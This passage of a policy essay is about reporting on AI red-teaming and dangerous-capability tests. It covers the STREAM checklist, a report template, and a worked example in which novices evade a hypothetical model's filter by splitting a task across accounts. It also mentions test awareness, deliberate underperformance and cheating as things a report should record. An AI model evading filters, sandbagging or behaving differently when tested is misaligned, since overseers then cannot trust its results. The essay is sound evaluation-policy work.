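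State AI laws could also indirectly hinder authorised testing. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a review by Disclose.io, covers ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills are now law. None of the ten regulates researchers or gives them a safe harbor. Disclose.io infers that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone testing a network with its owner's permission. Connecticut's law is the best of the ten on this point because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation. This definition excludes authorised tests, although developers can still refuse them.

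Drafters need to distinguish two kinds of permission. A hospital can allow a researcher to attack its network with Heron's help, but only Heron's developer can allow the researcher to try to defeat Heron's safeguards. A safe harbor for AI testing has to cover attempts to defeat safeguards, and the most direct way to do this is to forbid developers from suing or banning people who meet set conditions.

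The main argument against such a rule is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Heron's filter can't tell them apart, and if the developer had to leave suspicious accounts open until someone proved bad intent, the three petty criminals would benefit. The rule's conditions can deal with most of this problem. Researchers could register their accounts before they start, attack only systems they own or have permission to test, and report what they find to the developer before publishing. But registration would show the developer which accounts belong to researchers, and the developer could then give them a more cautious version of the model. The rule would have to prohibit that, and researchers could check by comparing some answers with those from an ordinary account.

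The Hacking Policy Council, a group of industry experts on security research, has urged the federal task force to protect legitimate research in its recommendations and to consult researchers directly. At its meeting on 12 November, the task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. That would protect operators, such as a power company that reports a break-in, but not researchers who discover that a model can cause one.

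## Writing the report and judging it

The official who decides whether Heron can be released will probably see only a written report, no matter who runs the tests. If the report omits the number of attempts or the token budget, the official can't use the results, even if the testing was careful. A sixty-page report can also make careless testing look impressive. Guidance therefore has to specify the contents of the report as well as the tests.

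### STREAM, a checklist for biology and chemistry tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting a model's results on chemical and biological benchmarks. Its three lead authors separately wrote drafts based on an earlier checklist, merged them, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two model reports, and the team reworded criteria so that different scorers would usually agree.

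The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to the threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline for comparison, and interpretation. Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version worth one point. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of the methods used, such as prompts, tools and harness. Full credit also requires details such as token limits and how the testers developed their prompts.

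The model report has to contain all the information. If Heron's developer uses a published benchmark, the report must repeat the human scores from the original paper, because readers who have to look for them may never see them. Developers may withhold dangerous details if they show them to an independent body, which then confirms in the report what it saw.

STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, so a developer could run a useless quiz, describe it perfectly and get full marks. Adding up the points can also mislead. If a report met every criterion except the one on model version, readers wouldn't know which version the developer tested. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion. They give half points for partly meeting a criterion to reward effort, and those points shouldn't count towards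 a pass.

### What three published reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At most 23 criteria can apply to one test, because some concern only human graders and others only automated ones. For 16 of the 23, at least one report met the minimum.

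No report came close to combining these good practices. On their best-documented tests, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. None of the three included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Small differences in reporting changed how the results read. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format, with one correct answer to pick. When SecureBio, which developed the test, made both models identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI did disclose its format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, but few readers would have guessed that the harder format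 would show a nine-point gain.

Google's chart compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not how it compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that Gemini beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. The comparison is rough for one test because the experts had faced a harder format.

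The three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed of their time, so the scorers' counts don't describe reports in 2026. All three scorers had helped to write the standard, but they let the companies object to their judgements. Their list of missing items is still a good guide to what a template should require.

### A template for red-team reports

STREAM doesn't cover red-teaming or uplift studies. A red team decides what to try next as it goes along, so its report also needs fields for the testers, the approaches they tried and the fixes that followed. The template below adds these fields to the main items in STREAM.

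| Field | What the developer writes | Without it, a reader could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Risk question | The attacker, the harm, and the success rate that would cause concern | Whether the tests addressed the danger that matters |
| System | Checkpoint, instructions, tools, and differences from the version on sale | Whether the results apply to the product |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on in each test | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a strong filter |
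| Testers | Employer, skills, hours and access | Whether a better team would have found more |
| Elicitation | Harness, prompts, tokens and attempts per task, and the score at half the budget | How far the score is below the model's real ability |
| Routes | Each way in that the testers tried, with the number of separate attempts | Whether an obvious route went untested |
| Results | Successes, what they are out of, and a 95% interval | Whether a difference could be luck |
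| Comparison | Results for people without the model, or for another model under the same conditions | Whether a score is high or low |
| Grading | Who or what graded the answers, and how often they erred | Whether the failures are real |
| Conduct | Signs of test awareness, holding back, leaked answers or cheating | Whether the model took the test as intended |
| Samples | Random transcripts and the worst one, with dangerous parts removed | How hard the tasks were |
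| Repairs | Each failure, the fix, and the result of a new test | Which weaknesses remain |
| Decision rule | The threshold, the date the developer set it, and the result that would have changed the decision | Whether the developer moved the threshold after seeing the score |
| Limits | What nobody tested, what the developer removed, and who disagreed | How much confidence the conclusion deserves |
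| Dates | When testing ended, when release began, and every later correction | Whether the results are out of date |

A developer that skipped part of the testing should write "not done" and give a reason, so that readers don't assume the developer did it but left it out of the report.

Even a routine entry in a report, such as the token budget, can change a comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first gave the budget for one test as "a 1M token limit". Six days later, the company corrected this to "an unlimited token budget". Anyone who had meanwhile compared the score with that of a rival model tested under a real one-million-token limit would have unknowingly favoured Opus 4.8.

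### Checking the GPT-6 Astra card

The chapter on jailbreaks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) fills in several of these fields well. OpenAI states that it attacked the model without the classifiers that protect the public product, so readers know that the refusal rates measure the model's training alone. The chapter gives 95% intervals for the rates on a fixed set of attacks. Half of those attacks came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which helps show whether Astra resists attacks in general or only those it was trained on.

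A second test used attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI plots the result against the number of attempts the attacker gets, and Astra succeeds at *n* attempts only if it withstands all *n*. An official worried about criminals with time for 200 attempts needs this kind of curve much more than an average per attempt.

The comparison with older models needs more care because OpenAI's attackers wrote the fixed set to defeat past GPT models. The company warns that those models were bound to do worse on it. Suppose two equally secure models each fail on a random 10% of 1,000 attacks. If testers keep only the 100 attacks that beat the first model, it will fail on all of them, while the second will fail on about 10. The adaptive test better supports the claim that Astra improved, because OpenAI held all of that test's attackers out of training.

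The jailbreak chapter is weaker on grading and samples, with no error rate for whatever graded the answers and no example of an attack. The card's monitoring chapter handles grading better. OpenAI staff read transcripts behind some surprising scores and found that most of the apparent misses in one test came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader. They also left out results based on fewer than three positive cases.

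The card also has a change log. Within four weeks of release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a faulty configuration, clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and removed a confusing chart. A company that logs its mistakes can look less careful than one that admits none, so officials should avoid punishing it for the log.

### The same tests, reported twice

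Suppose a rule requires Heron's developer to "report the results of red-team testing" and specifies nothing else. The developer could comply with this:

> We carried out extensive red-teaming of Heron before release. We found no serious risk.

Under the template, the developer would have to report the same tests like this:

> We asked whether three people without hacking skills, each with a paid account, could use Heron to get into a hospital's payroll system within two weeks in more than one campaign out of ten. For Heron's own ability, we set a threshold of 50% of our practice networks. We registered both figures with the regulator before testing began. We tested the version we plan to sell and a copy with refusals trained away and the filter disconnected.

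| Test | Safeguards | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice networks, basic harness, one attempt each | Off | 12 of 40 (30%) | 17% to 47% |
| Practice networks, improved harness, up to five attempts of 50 million tokens | Off | 22 of 40 (55%) | 38% to 71% |
| Single-message requests for forbidden help | On | 0 of 300 | upper bound 1.0% |
| Two-week campaigns against a copy of the payroll system | On | 3 of 20 (15%) | 3% to 38% |

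> Our staff ran the first three tests and spent three weeks on the improved harness. Heron broke into 21 networks with half the tokens, so it was still improving when we stopped, and 55% is a minimum. Software checked each break-in, and a person read the transcript of every success. We found no cheating. A language model graded the 300 answers and flagged six. Two people read those six and found none forbidden. The grader caught 94 of 100 harmful answers we had planted. Heron's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 120 cases. If we count only the other 180, the upper bound is 1.7%. An outside firm recruited 60 novices for the campaigns. All three successful groups split the job among their accounts. We have since changed the filter to look for this, but have not repeated the campaigns. We did not test requests in other languages, and no security staff defended the payroll system.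 One of our five reviewers wanted to delay the release.

The company could have written the short version without anyone lying. Its staff worked for weeks, Heron refused all 300 requests, and its score in the basic harness was below the threshold. Even the three successful campaigns don't prove much by themselves, since a true success rate of exactly one in ten would produce three or more successes in 20 campaigns about 32% of the time.

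The full report shows that Heron's best score is over the developer's own threshold, and that novices got into the payroll system by a route that the 300 requests never covered. The developer has a repair for that route but no evidence that it works. The official should therefore ask for stronger safeguards and a new round of campaigns before Heron goes on sale. An official who read only the short version would have no reason to hold Heron back, and could hardly work out what to ask for from the phrase "extensive red-teaming".

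### Who has to prove what

The developer may rightly object that three successes in 20 don't show a rate above 10%. Since they don't rule one out either, the outcome depends on the burden of proof, meaning who loses when the evidence is unclear.

If the official has to prove danger with 95% confidence, at least five of the 20 campaigns must succeed. If the developer has to prove safety with the same confidence, 20 campaigns aren't enough even if all of them fail, because the upper bound on the success rate would still be 14%. The developer would need 29 failed campaigns in a row. So if zero to four of the 20 campaigns succeed, Heron goes on sale when the burden of proof is on the official and stays off the market when it is on the developer.

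Who carries the burden of proof also affects how much testing developers do. If the official carries it, developers benefit from testing less. A developer that ran only five campaigns would be safe from intervention unless at least three succeeded. A developer that carries the burden itself has to collect more evidence to clear the threshold, which is a strong reason to put the burden on developers for the most serious risks. The rule then has to state how much evidence is enough, such as an upper bound below 10% on the success rate.

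OpenAI accepted something like this burden for Astra. Under its policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August, after a few days of preliminary results, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor the model in all its agentic uses, including training.

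On 1 September, OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a finding that Astra met the threshold. By then, experts had watched Astra build a working attack on a hardened browser and find a way to take full control of a hardened operating system. It had also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during a benchmark. If the company had waited for this proof before acting, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

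Caution also has drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. If Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, some of that disruption would have been unnecessary. A temporary precaution seems reasonable when the result is unclear, but an official who wants to fine a company or ban a model permanently should have to prove the case.

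OpenAI's rule is still hard for an outsider to check. The published threshold doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and the company alone decided that Astra had crossed it and that Astra's safeguards made release acceptable. The decision that release was acceptable matters more to the public. A report should support it with evidence as good as the evidence that Astra crossed the threshold, including which safeguard failure would have stopped the release.

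Anthropic has often judged a new model's risk by comparing the model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This comparison saves effort and is reasonable as long as the older assessment holds. In September 2026, however, Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low" with the release of Fable 5.1, because recent incidents had made the company less certain. A developer that revises an assessment should revisit every report that relied on it.

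A threshold can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a model's ability to help develop new chemical or biological weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, the description used to focus on help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. A model that greatly speeds up a competent team but can't replace its best scientist might meet the old threshold and not the new one.

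Anthropic calls the change to the threshold's wording a clarification, and may always have applied the threshold in the stricter sense. Readers can't tell whether it did from a report that gives only the finding "CB-2 not reached". They need the wording in force when testing began and the results that would have led to a finding that CB-2 was reached.

A developer can also reach the right decision through a bad process. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought its process was "breaking down" and could not be relied on for later models. An official who judges a report only by whether the model later caused harm will miss a bad process until it leads to a bad decision.

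### When the report is due

A report written later in development describes the product more accurately but leaves less time to act on it. OpenAI published Astra's card on the day release began, so outsiders could not have questioned it beforehand, but a report written months earlier would have described an unfinished model.

A single deadline can't solve this, because some of the danger comes before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats internal development and testing as sources of risk. For Astra, the company introduced alignment tests that can block internal use, then restricted access for a period before most staff could use the model as a coding agent. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers developers one format for reports on internal use that should satisfy three sets of rules, including the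 EU's Code of Practice.

For Heron, the developer could write three reports of very different lengths:

- Before anyone leaves Heron running overnight on the company's network, a page or two on its hacking ability, the containment in place and who can shut it down.
- Ten business days before the banks and utilities receive Heron on 1 March, the full template.
- After release, a correction whenever a result proves wrong, and a new entry whenever someone finds a serious way past the safeguards.

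The ten days give the reader time to consider the results before release. STREAM has a related criterion, under which developers state how long their own safety staff had to do this. If Heron's last test ended on a Thursday and the banks got the model on Friday, nobody had time to change the decision, however good the test was. The developer will probably fix small faults during the ten days, and a short retest is enough to cover those fixes.

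### Details that would help an attacker

Publishing how three groups of novices got into a payroll system could teach others to do it. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of companies, warns in its *Issue Brief* on biological tests that even a report with no instructions may draw attention to a way of misusing AI that some readers had not considered.

The forum proposes three tiers of disclosure, with the public seeing the least. Its members would have less explaining to do under a generous rule on secrecy, so a regulator should decide for itself what goes in each tier. For Heron, the tiers might look like this:

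- The public sees the risk question, the counts and intervals, the token budget, the testers' hours, the grader's errors and the limits.
- The regulator and approved evaluators also see full transcripts, including how the groups divided the job among their accounts.
- A few people with security clearance see anything that would help with a weapon of mass destruction.

Hardly anything in the first tier would help a criminal. The finding that novices succeeded in three of 20 campaigns might encourage one, but it would also warn hospitals. The developer should mark every gap in the public version, and an independent reader should confirm that the missing text is as described. Anthropic's first Risk Report under version 3 of its safety policy marks one such gap by listing an appendix as redacted in the table of contents. Secrecy about a repaired weakness should also end on a set date, or the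 second tier will fill up with old findings that are withheld only because they are embarrassing.

Some details have to stay hidden from the developer as well. SecureBio doesn't give companies the answers to its private tests, and it reports only overall scores so that they can't train a model to do better on particular tasks. A template that required every outside tester to disclose its questions would make those tests unreliable for the next model.

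### Fixed fields and changing methods

After a few years of filing reports, Heron's developer might have a stock paragraph for every field, and officials might check that each field contains text without asking whether the text makes sense. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague prompts with specific ones. A developer can answer "How did you develop the test?" with generalities, but not when asked whether anyone independent reviewed the answer key. Some padding will still get through, and only a reader with the time and skill to ask follow-up questions can deal with it.

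A template could also keep requiring tests that no longer work. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University that models are mastering evaluations within months that were meant to stay difficult for years. Reports filed under a 2024 rule that required a score on a particular set of hacking puzzles would by now show perfect scores.

Guidance should specify the fields a report must contain and leave the methods open. "Tokens per attempt" will still be worth recording when today's practice networks are obsolete. The fields will also need revision, but less often. EvalEval, a newer project that collects evaluation results, asks contributors to document the harness and the maximum number of tokens. For tests of agents, it also asks for the evaluation's plan and limits. A regulator could review its own list once a year and number each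 version.

Without fixed fields, though, reports are harder to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 others on Hugging Face. It found 947 different section names, and information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. An official comparing Heron with Egret would first have to work out whether "responsible deployment" in one report covers the same topics as "safety considerations" in the other.

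### Small developers

Writing the report takes little effort compared with running the tests behind it. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria, and they supply a three-page form. Regulators can automate part of the checking. Mamirov and colleagues scored the documents of 50 models for less than $3 in total, although automated checks find empty fields much more easily than false entries.

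The tests themselves can be expensive. If each of the 60 novices in Heron's campaigns worked for 80 hours at $20 an hour, their pay alone came to $96,000. A large developer could easily afford that, but it could bankrupt an eight-person company whose model summarises legal contracts and probably couldn't break into a computer system.

A coverage threshold would spare such a company the full requirements. Every developer whose training run exceeds a modest size would fill in the report's first few fields and run a screening test of the model's own abilities, such as the $2,000 test on the practice networks. Only models that do well on the screening test would need campaigns with people and the full report. STREAM similarly lets the developer of a weaker model compare it with a stronger one instead of paying experts to take the test.

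The threshold should depend on the model, not on the company's income or number of employees. Eight people could train a powerful open-weight model further on hacking and publish the result, which would do as much harm as if a large company had released it. The regulator should also supply the screening test, because a developer that hopes to stay below the threshold has an incentive to choose an easy one.
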